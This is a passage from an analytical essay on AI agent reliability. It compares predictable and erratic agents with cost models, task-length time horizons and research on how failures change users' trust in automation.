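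A's failures don't have to be the same every time for this to hold. If A gave no advance warning but stopped with an error message on the 20 tasks it couldn't do, its user would still spend 600 minutes and check nothing. If A's failures were silent but harmless, she could ignore them. A is valuable because its user can foresee its failures, notice them easily or safely ignore them, and another agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time may have none of these advantages.

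### How long does checking take in real work?

In the model, A beats a fully checked B when checking takes more than a tenth of the time needed to do the task by hand. The best available comparison comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts judged the results. According to Lijo, the 220 tasks that OpenAI published took an expert 404 minutes each on average, and a review took 109 minutes, or 27 percent as long.

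At that rate, an agent like B would take about 149 minutes of its user's time per task, 109 for the review and 40 for redoing failures. An agent like A would take 81. A would still tie with B if its success rate were as low as 63 percent. The 109 minutes may be too high, though, because graders spent that time comparing two or more pieces of work. A user who only has to decide whether one result is good enough might be quicker.

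Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time experts would save by trying a model and redoing its failures themselves. GPT-5 produced its results 90 times faster than the experts, but after one attempt, a review and any necessary redoing, the whole job was only 1.12 times faster than without it. With GPT-4o, an older model, the experts would have been slower than working alone. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated the calculation for the newer GPT-5.2 in *Management as AI superpower* (2026). That model matched or beat the experts 72 percent of the time, and he estimated that it would save three hours on a seven-hour task, with an hour spent checking. Better models reduce the time experts spend redoing work, but they don't by themselves shorten the reviews. Lijo points out that as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every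 result, even an instant and perfect model could make the job only 3.7 times faster.

The programmer Glyph proposed a similar calculation in *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), "futzing" being his word for fiddling with an AI system until it gives the right answer:

futzing fraction = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

Glyph's fraction is (W + I + C + E) / (P × H), where W is the time to write a prompt, I is the time the model takes to run, C is the time to check the result, and E is the price of the run, converted into working time. P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the time the task takes by hand. If the fraction is above 1, the user would be better off without the AI. In Glyph's example, a task that takes 45 minutes by hand takes five minutes to prompt, one to run and five to check. If the model needs two attempts on average, the fraction is 0.49. It rises to 0.98 at four attempts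 and 1.22 at five.

For Agent B, counting only the time for checks, the fraction is c / (0.9 × 30), or c / 27. So B saves time over working by hand if a check takes less than 27 minutes, but A saves more time than B once a check takes more than 3 minutes. A user who compares B only with having no agent could be satisfied with it without noticing that a less capable agent would have saved her more time.

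The fraction can also make A look worse than it is. With A's average success rate of 0.8, the fraction is c / 24, which is worse than B's at every c. But that average doesn't apply to A's user, who uses A without checking on tasks where P is 1 and avoids it on tasks where P is 0, because retrying wouldn't help. To account for this, she would have to calculate the fraction separately for each kind of task.

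Glyph thinks people badly underestimate how much time checking takes. He compares using a language model to playing a slot machine, because a prompt that saves four hours is more memorable than a series of ten-minute failures. People also judge strangers' expertise partly by their use of technical language, which language models use well even when their answers are wrong. If a junior employee can't tell that an answer is wrong, a senior colleague may later have to spend time on it too. These are arguments rather than measurements, but each is a reason to suspect that a user who estimates her checking time at 2 minutes actually spends more than the 3-minute threshold.

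When the cost of checking is close to a threshold, a small change can completely alter what a user should do. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds up the costs of doing a task, running an AI, checking its work and redoing what it got wrong, and finds that abrupt switches in behaviour are a general feature of costly checking. Lijo observed one in an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs. The instructions said that a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 2 percent, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5 percent it checked every line in just over half of the reviews, and at 10 percent, which is B's error rate, it did so every time. The reviewer was an AI model following figures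 in its instructions, so people may well follow the threshold less closely.

### How much does a missed mistake cost?

There is less evidence about how much harm missed mistakes do. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that colleagues pass on. Respondents reported spending 111 minutes on each instance, about 20 minutes more than they thought the sender would have needed to do the work properly. This implies that the tasks would take about 91 minutes by hand, compared with 30 in the model. For A to beat an unchecked B on tasks of that length, a missed mistake would have to take up more than 182 minutes, compared with 60 in the model, so the survey favours B. But the recipients had noticed that the work was bad, and a mistake that nobody notices could do far more harm,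 or none.

Lijo calculated a similar threshold for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 percent of the time and took about 38 minutes. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took about 26 minutes but were right only 60 percent of the time. The time saved was worth the extra errors only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that figure, and it seems very low for business advice.

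The damage from failures can also be uneven, which an average doesn't show. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 3 percent of the failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Suppose that 3 percent of B's failures are catastrophic and the rest do no harm. The average failure then sets the user back more than 60 minutes if a catastrophe sets her back more than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. A wrong diagnosis could easily do that. At this rate, B's user would see one catastrophe in about 330 tasks, so she might work happily for a long time before encountering one.

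Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, sorts agents by how often they make mistakes and how serious the mistakes are. In *It's time to be right* (2026), he describes who would use an agent in each of four cases.

| | Minor mistakes | Serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | People whose work can be rough, such as one-off scripts | Almost nobody |
| Rare | Everybody | Experts who can review and debug the work |

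Brooker hypothesizes that how widely people use agents will depend more on the agents' mistakes than on limits to what they can do, but he offers no data for this. The grid still helps explain why people can disagree about the same agent, because Brooker counts only the mistakes that users experience. Agent A fails on a fifth of all tasks, but a user who knows its limits never sees those failures, so for her it belongs in the bottom row. For a newcomer, A belongs in the top row, with twice as many mistakes as B. Expertise also matters when mistakes are rare but serious, because an expert may need three minutes to check a result that a beginner couldn't check at all.

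### Agents that assist and agents that act alone

An inconsistent suggestion is annoying but not dangerous if a person reviews it first. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants became so popular despite being unreliable. The cost model gives a more specific reason why B suits work that a person reviews.

The user may have to read every result anyway, because the law requires it or because she needs to understand the code she is responsible for. A then takes 80c + 600 minutes of her time and B takes 100c + 300. A takes less time only if a check lasts more than 15 minutes, which is half as long as doing the task by hand. In GDPval, a review took 27 percent as long as doing the work by hand. That is between the two thresholds of 10 and 50 percent, so for work like that, A is better if the user would stop reading its results and B is better if she would keep reading them.

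When an agent acts alone, only the cost of a missed mistake matters. Suppose an airline receives 100 refund requests and a member of staff needs 30 minutes to handle one. With A, the airline sends 20 requests to its staff. B handles all 100 and gets ten wrong. A is better if a wrong decision costs more than an hour of staff time, counting complaints, corrections and lost customers. But nobody reads the requests before the agent does, so the airline needs software that recognises the 20 kinds A can't handle. If that software misses half, A makes as many wrong decisions as B, and the airline still pays staff to handle the other ten requests.

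### Is there anything special about 80 percent?

The cost model has no special threshold at 80 percent. At GDPval's review times, A matched B with a success rate of 63 percent. The case for A gets weaker as B improves, unless A improves too. If B's success rate rose to 99 percent, A at 80 percent would beat a checked B only if a check took more than 19 percent of the time needed to do the task by hand, and would beat an unchecked B only if a missed mistake lost the user more than 600 minutes.

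Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, reached a similar conclusion about systems that advise a person on a decision. In their model, the user either accepts the advice or solves the problem herself. She should accept it when the chance that it is right is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

where a is her own success rate, λ is the cost of solving the problem herself and β is the penalty for a mistake, both measured against a reward of 1 for a correct decision. If she is always right, solving costs 0.5 and the penalty is 1, she should accept advice that is at least 75 percent likely to be right. If the penalty is 9, the threshold rises to 95 percent.

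She ignores advice below the threshold, so the system's accuracy there doesn't matter. Bansal and colleagues argued that it could be worth giving up some accuracy on those cases to make the system more dependable on the rest. They trained simple classifiers to maximise the expected value of the person's and the system's work together. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, one classifier's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points while the value it delivered rose from 0.593 to 0.654. But on all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, the delivered value fell, although the expected value usually rose. The argument is sound in theory, but these experiments suggest that developers can give up accuracy without gaining anything useful.

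Research on older automation has produced what looks like a general threshold of 70 percent reliability, above which an imperfect aid helps more than it harms. The research covers diagnostic aids, which warn people about something they are also watching for themselves, such as two aircraft on course to collide. *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), describes a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened performance, and zero otherwise. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the share of cases the aid got right. The line crossed zero at 70 percent, with a 95 percent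 confidence interval from 63 to 77.

An aid can be worse than nothing because people don't always ignore bad advice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75 percent reliability and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better without one.

The evidence for an exact figure is weak. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and estimated a threshold of 65 percent, with a confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent. The aid's accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in results. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and without them there would have been no threshold to estimate.

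The 70 percent threshold is also hard to apply to agents. The people in these studies had all the information the aid had and could do the task themselves, while an agent's user often sees only the finished result. Many of the aids gave a yes-or-no answer, which a coin toss would get right half the time. An agent that fixes 30 percent of difficult software bugs is doing much better than chance, and it could be very useful to someone with good automatic tests. Both A and B are above 70 percent, so the threshold doesn't help users choose between them.

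## How much ability must be given up to make an agent reliable?

A developer can often make a single model behave more like agent A or more like agent B in the example by choosing its tasks. An agent that fails half of its day-long tasks may rarely fail a ten-minute one, and an agent that is erratic across a whole company's work may be dependable on one part of it. Limiting an agent to the tasks it does reliably means it does less, and how much less depends on how its failures are spread over the tasks.

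### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes a ten-step task only about 60 percent of the time. To complete 80 percent of ten-step tasks, it would need to get about 97.8 percent of steps right, which means making fewer than half as many errors. Alternatively, the developer could keep the same model and cut the task to four steps, which would raise the success rate to 81 percent.

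The formula treats every error as final, but an agent can often correct its errors. A coding agent that mistypes a name gets an error message when it runs the program, and can correct the name. If the 95 percent agent repaired half of its errors, it would complete 78 percent of ten-step tasks. Repairing about 56 percent of its errors would raise that to 80 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) names the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons agents can do longer tasks than they used to. But the agent needs some sign that it has made a mistake, and a wrong date in a flight booking produces no error message.

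The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose an agent never makes an error on half of its tasks and gets 90 percent of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95 percent per step, but it completes 67 percent of ten-step tasks instead of 60 percent. All of its failures are in the harder half, so a user who can tell which half a task belongs to has something close to Agent A.

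### How long a task can current agents complete?

Steps are awkward to count because one agent may do in one action what another does in ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task on which it should succeed half the time, and defines the 80 percent horizon in the same way. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon refers to the expert's working time, not the agent's.

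METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were about 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. METR corrected a mistake in its method in early March, and that week *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the model's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra,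 who works at METR, explained that the benchmark had few very long tasks and that people had often guessed how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In May METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual standard of a 50 percent success rate. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

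The trend is more certain than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

### How much shorter do the tasks have to be?

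In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with length. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives agents a half-life, as radioactive atoms have:

success rate = 2^(−t / h)

If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. Solving the formula for the task length t shows how much shorter tasks must be for the agent to reach a higher success rate.

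| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | For an agent with a 10-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

Under this model, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent cuts the length of tasks an agent can complete by about two-thirds, and raising it to 99 percent cuts nearly all of the rest.

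Newer agents seem to give up more ability for reliability than Ord's model predicts. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, or 0.18 of its 50 percent horizon, while the model would predict 44 minutes, or 0.32. The first estimates for Opus 4.6 give a ratio of only 0.07. That figure is uncertain, but even if the true 50 percent horizon were at the bottom of Cotra's range, the ratio would be 0.2, still well below 0.32. GPT-5's figures come from an older set of tasks, but that probably matters little, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set, the new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

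Nobody has properly measured a 99 percent horizon. METR says measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For GPT-5, Ord's model gives a 99 percent horizon of about two minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about 30 seconds.

The most likely reason for the poor fit is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If Ord's formula had applied equally to every task, GPT-5 would have got the same result in all six runs on only 3 to 7 percent of them.

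Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the kinds of task and 10 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Ord's model fits each kind of task exactly but not the mixture. A user who can't tell the kinds apart has to limit the agent to 20-minute tasks for 80 percent success. If she can tell them apart, she can give it three-hour tasks of the second kind with the same success rate. So users may give up much less ability by finding out what an agent is good at than by shortening everything it does.

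Shortening a task can also help less than the formula suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Cutting a five-hour task to 30 minutes should therefore help a lot, but cutting it further to three minutes should help very little.

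Dividing a task into pieces makes an agent more reliable when a person or an automatic test checks each piece before the next one starts, so that an early mistake doesn't ruin the rest. If the agent simply does the pieces one after another, four 15-minute pieces contain as many chances to fail as the original hour.

### Choosing the right kinds of task

OpenAI's figures on its own coding agents suggest that success can vary widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that the agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A manager who used the agents only to check training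 runs would come close to the 80 percent mark without waiting for a better model. The agents may do better on these checks partly because the checks are shorter or simpler, and the manager couldn't tell from the success rate alone whether the failures are predictable.

Benchmarks probably make these limits look wider than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. By Naam's reconstruction, the best models' 80 percent horizon on METR's kind of task should have been 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for work inside Google (about 9 minutes).

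The exact multiples deserve little trust. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on a general index of AI ability, not from METR's tests. An 80 percent horizon can also mislead when work is mixed. If an agent fails more than a fifth of even the shortest tasks, perhaps because it lacks some background that every employee has, its 80 percent horizon is close to zero however well it does everything else. But the direction of the gap is believable. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

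### What companies give up in practice

Companies that put agents to work in 2025 mostly limited how long they ran without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in full or trial use. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68 percent said their agent ran at most ten before a person intervened, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Agents still in development typically ran for longer.

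Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated copy of the system, where automatic tests checked its changes.

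Other teams limited the harm a mistake could do, without making mistakes less frequent. One company's agent investigates faults in live systems, but it can only read them and write a report for an engineer. Other teams serve employees first, because a colleague can catch an error that would do more harm if it reached a customer.

Thirty-eight percent of respondents ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development challenge. Compliance was second among the figures that Pan and colleagues highlight, at 17 percent. The researchers conclude that organisations deliberately trade ability for control. That seems to be what the teams intended, although some also limited steps to save time or because the problem needed no more. It doesn't prove that the trade works, because the main analysis covers only agents that reached users and can't show how many equally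 narrow ones failed.

The teams did not seem to lose much by it. Those interviewed said agents taking minutes to respond were still ten times faster than people doing the same work. Of the survey respondents who had compared their agent with other software or human workers, 83 percent preferred the agent. The data end in November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and companies may well allow more steps now.

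Salesforce, a business software company, gives a detailed example of replacing an agent's free choice with a fixed procedure. Sharma and Hegde's *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* describes an agent meant to reduce wasted computing capacity across thousands of the company's services, most of which were using less than a fifth of the processing power they had requested. The agent had to find the setting that controlled each service, work out a better value and propose the change. The settings were scattered across several systems that could override one another, and even experienced engineers had trouble finding the one in effect.

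The engineers first wrote longer instructions, with a new exception for every failure. Then they divided the work among several agents, tried newer models and added agents to review the results. The same code, usage data and goal could still lead to a different plan on each run.

Taking the calculation away from the model worked. An agent now reads the code and describes the settings it finds. An ordinary optimisation program then calculates the new values, and always gives the same answer for the same description. A second agent writes the changes, which must pass automatic checks. Sharma and Hegde say that reliability improved dramatically, but they give no figures, and the first agent can still misread the settings. Salesforce doesn't seem to have given up any ability by moving the calculation, since a language model was never the best tool for it.

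### Will better models settle the matter?

Developers might be able to stop making these sacrifices if agents keep improving. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much more slowly than success rates, but they give three reasons why their pessimism could be wrong. First, their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Second, success rates might become so high that nobody minds how the remaining failures are distributed. Third, reliability may be improving fast enough even if it improves more slowly than success rates, since a straight line through their results reaches perfect reliability in about three years.

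They don't trust the straight line, because they expect each further nine of reliability to be about as hard to reach as the last, as in Karpathy's "march of nines". They also think high-stakes autonomous work needs a success rate of 99.9 to 99.999 percent before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and that agents built on language models are not on track to get there.

The second reason is strong for ordinary work. If Agent B succeeded 99.9 percent of the time on 30-minute tasks, Agent A at 80 percent would beat an unchecked B only if a missed mistake lost the user more than 100 hours. Few office errors do that much damage. At 99.999 percent the threshold is 10,000 hours, which leaves cases like running a power station or treating a patient. The Princeton range is therefore reasonable for the work it was meant for, but far too strict for most of what people ask agents to do.

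Reliability could still improve quickly even if each nine is equally hard to add. In Ord's model, an agent with a horizon ten times longer fails about a tenth as often on any short task. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in almost exactly a year, so agents would gain one nine a year on tasks of a fixed length. METR says the trends at 50 and 80 percent success are very similar, and expects the same at higher success rates.

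But the same calculation gives implausible results for today's agents. It implies that an agent with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on 99.7 percent of ten-minute tasks. Naam's estimates suggest that the figure for real work at OpenAI and Google is closer to 80 percent. The causes of most failures on short, messy tasks don't seem to diminish as fast as METR's horizon grows. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extending METR's trend would predict.

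Developers can also use up the improvement by giving agents longer tasks. When a model's horizon doubles, a company will see about half as many failures if it keeps its tasks the same length, but as many as before if it doubles the length. Competition pushes many developers towards longer tasks. Their users would then see the same failure rate on work that takes longer to check and redo.

The research group Epoch AI has tested current models on work its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with an average of 65 percent of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. If Epoch marked both rounds the same way,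 Fable gained 17 points in a single release, which is a good reason to wait for newer models.

Yet none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes them bad at recognising when they have failed.

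Fable's 82 percent is an average mark, so it isn't comparable to Agent A's success rate, which is the share of tasks finished. An Epoch employee would get work that is mostly good but never quite good enough, and would have to check all of it to find the parts that need fixing.

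## How do failures change users' trust in an agent?

Users judge an agent's reliability by the failures they happen to notice, whereas in the cost model they act on an accurate idea of how often it fails. One memorable mistake may count for more than dozens of good results. If some kinds of failure reduce trust more than others, users could trust one agent much more than another with the same success rate.

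The main experiments on how failures change users' trust are older than language-model agents. Their participants worked with factory controllers, detection aids, statistical forecasts and a simulated classifier, so applying the results to agents takes some guesswork.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a user thinks and feels about an agent, which is distinct from how she uses it (reliance). Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that something "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This attitude is based on beliefs about the machine and influences reliance without fully determining it. A user might trust an agent completely and still do a two-minute task herself because writing the request would take longer.

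Users also compare an agent's ability with their own. Lee and See describe an experiment in which a car navigation aid's errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, an experienced programmer might stop relying on a coding agent after fewer mistakes than a beginner would.

People's behavior can contradict what they say about trust. In another study that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred help from automated aids, but they were more likely to reject it than help from humans. Some researchers therefore measure both. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked participants how much they trusted a model and counted how often participants changed their own predictions to match the model's.

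How much a user trusts Agent A or Agent B overall matters less than whether she trusts it with the right tasks, which Lee and See call functional specificity. A's user has to learn which tasks those are, because she should trust it completely with 80 kinds of task and not at all with the other 20. B's user doesn't need to learn this kind of detail, since she should be 90 percent confident in every result.

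### Errors that vary from one time to the next

In the classic experiments on erratic machines, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), operators of a simulated pasteurising plant chose between leaving a pump on automatic control and running it by hand. The automatic pump erred by a constant amount in some conditions and by a varying amount in others. Operators can work around a constant error, for example by asking for ten more litres if the pump always delivers ten too few, but they can't do this if the error keeps changing.

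From this work and a later experiment, Lee and See conclude that the damage a fault does to trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. This implies that a varying error reduces trust more than a constant error of the same size. The evidence is indirect because the two faults differed in size, so the inference assumes that a large constant error reduces trust at least as much as a small constant one, which seems safe.

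Constant errors still lower trust. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced it, even when the plant's overall performance wasn't affected. Operators who distrusted one function of a component also came to distrust another function of the same component, but their distrust did not spread to independent components. They used the automation they trusted and ran the rest by hand.

An AI agent has no obvious division into separate components, since the same text box accepts requests to book a flight, summarise a contract and fix a program. If users regard the agent as one machine, A's failures at booking flights could make them trust it less with contracts, which it always gets right. They would then do by hand some tasks that they could have given to A. In the cost model, ten such tasks per hundred were enough to double the checking time at which A beats B.

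An operator who understands a pump's constant error can correct it and keep using the pump, but Agent A's user can't correct its failures and can at best avoid giving it the tasks it fails at. Lee and See cite one result that suggests people are willing to do this, in which people kept relying on faulty automation when they had known about the fault beforehand.

FORRT's database of replications, in its entry for *Trust in automation. Part II*, records one attempt to repeat the pasteuriser experiments, from 2021, and classes it as failed. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, explain that the disputed finding is Muir and Moray's conclusion that trust depends first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the replication, dependability mattered most throughout. That doesn't contradict the result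 on varying errors, but it is a reason to be careful with the original experiments.

### How trust recovers

Trust falls and recovers gradually. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray in which participants ran a similar plant for 10 practice trials and 50 more over three days. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. According to Lee and See, trust drops most immediately after a fault, and smaller effects continue for some time. Trust may never fully recover, even if the machine works perfectly from then on. This may be because people who have switched to manual control no longer see the automatic controller working properly.

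A permanent fault, by contrast, keeps lowering trust until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. This is probably the best argument in the older research for preferring Agent A to Agent B, since only A's user can eventually understand the agent's failures.

Failures affect trust more strongly than successes do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave participants an aid for identifying and managing faults, and varied how long participants used it before it failed. A failure affected participants' trust more than correct recommendations did. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* draws the same conclusion from earlier research.

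This could be a serious problem for B. Suppose, for illustration, that one failure cancels the effect of ten successes. If B's user notices every failure, she trusts B a little less after each hundred tasks, even though B gets 90 of them right. If A's user avoids the 20 kinds of task that A fails, she sees 80 successes and no failures, so her trust rises. If she gives A all 100 tasks, she sees 20 failures and her trust falls faster than it would with B.

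All this assumes that users notice the failures. A silent failure may even raise trust until someone discovers it.

### Early failures and late ones

Users seem to judge a machine harshly for a bad start. Lee and See report that people who first used an aid when it performed poorly trusted and relied on it less, even after it had improved. Trust held up better when the aid started well and got worse. This may be because people who distrust a machine stop using it and so don't find out that it has improved.

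If this also happens with agents, people who tried one in 2025 may have an outdated opinion of its much more capable successors. Agent A is at a disadvantage because it fails most often at the beginning, before its user has learned which tasks to avoid, and she may stop using it before she can benefit from that knowledge.

A good start doesn't always protect trust, though. Lee and See also cite evidence that people who expect a machine to be perfect may reject it once they find it isn't. An agent's brilliant demonstration could easily create that expectation.

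They also collected estimates of the success rate below which trust drops sharply, which were 90, 70 and 60 percent. The rate seems to depend on the system and the setting, so 80 percent is not a fixed threshold for trust, just as it was not for cost.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known experiments on this subject compare an algorithm with a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants forecast real outcomes, then chose whether a statistical model or a person would make the forecasts that decided their bonus. That person was the participant or, in the last study, someone else.

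In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used each applicant's test scores, essays and work experience to predict how the applicant had later ranked among classmates, as a percentile. One group first saw how well the model predicted the results of 15 applicants, a second saw how well they themselves did, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Participants then chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or their own for ten new applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer.

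In the group that saw both the model's results and their own, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model, compared with $1.38 by betting on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform them.

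Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as the participants. The result was the same in a study of 410 people and in a larger one of 1,036. Among people who had seen the model win, the effect was statistically significant in three of the four studies that could test it, but not in the smaller airline study.

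In the first study, participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less confident in it. They rated their confidence at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 among those who had not seen the forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts made no significant difference to their confidence in themselves. After seeing the model's forecasts, people were about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and most of those who were equally confident in both bet on themselves. Their reliance on the model therefore fell further than their drop in trust alone would explain.

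Part of people's loss of confidence in the machines was justified. In the larger airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen no forecasts | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected by people who had seen that forecaster's results | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Actual number | 6.0 | 2.2 |

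People who had watched the model expected half as many exact forecasts from it as people who hadn't, but even that was far too many. Their expectations of themselves also fell by half, so watching the errors made them more realistic about both forecasters. Their mistake was to turn against the model even though it was the better forecaster.

The effect was not always large. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 55 percent of those who had watched it forecast bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

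Researchers have often overgeneralized this result. In *Algorithm appreciation: People prefer algorithmic to human judgment*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that the earlier paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, but that others cite it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. The original data support this criticism, since people who had not yet seen the model's forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves.

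These experiments are mainly relevant to whether a user who has seen an agent fail will keep using it or do the work herself. They don't test whether she would prefer one agent to another.

Another finding may count against A, though. Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that is why they forgave human errors more easily, an agent that fails at the same task in the same way every time might annoy them more than one whose failures are scattered. The experiments didn't test this, and participants saw the correct answer after every forecast, whereas users of agents often don't.

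### Mistakes that look easy

People also care what an agent gets wrong. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had participants search for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and its errors were misses or false alarms.

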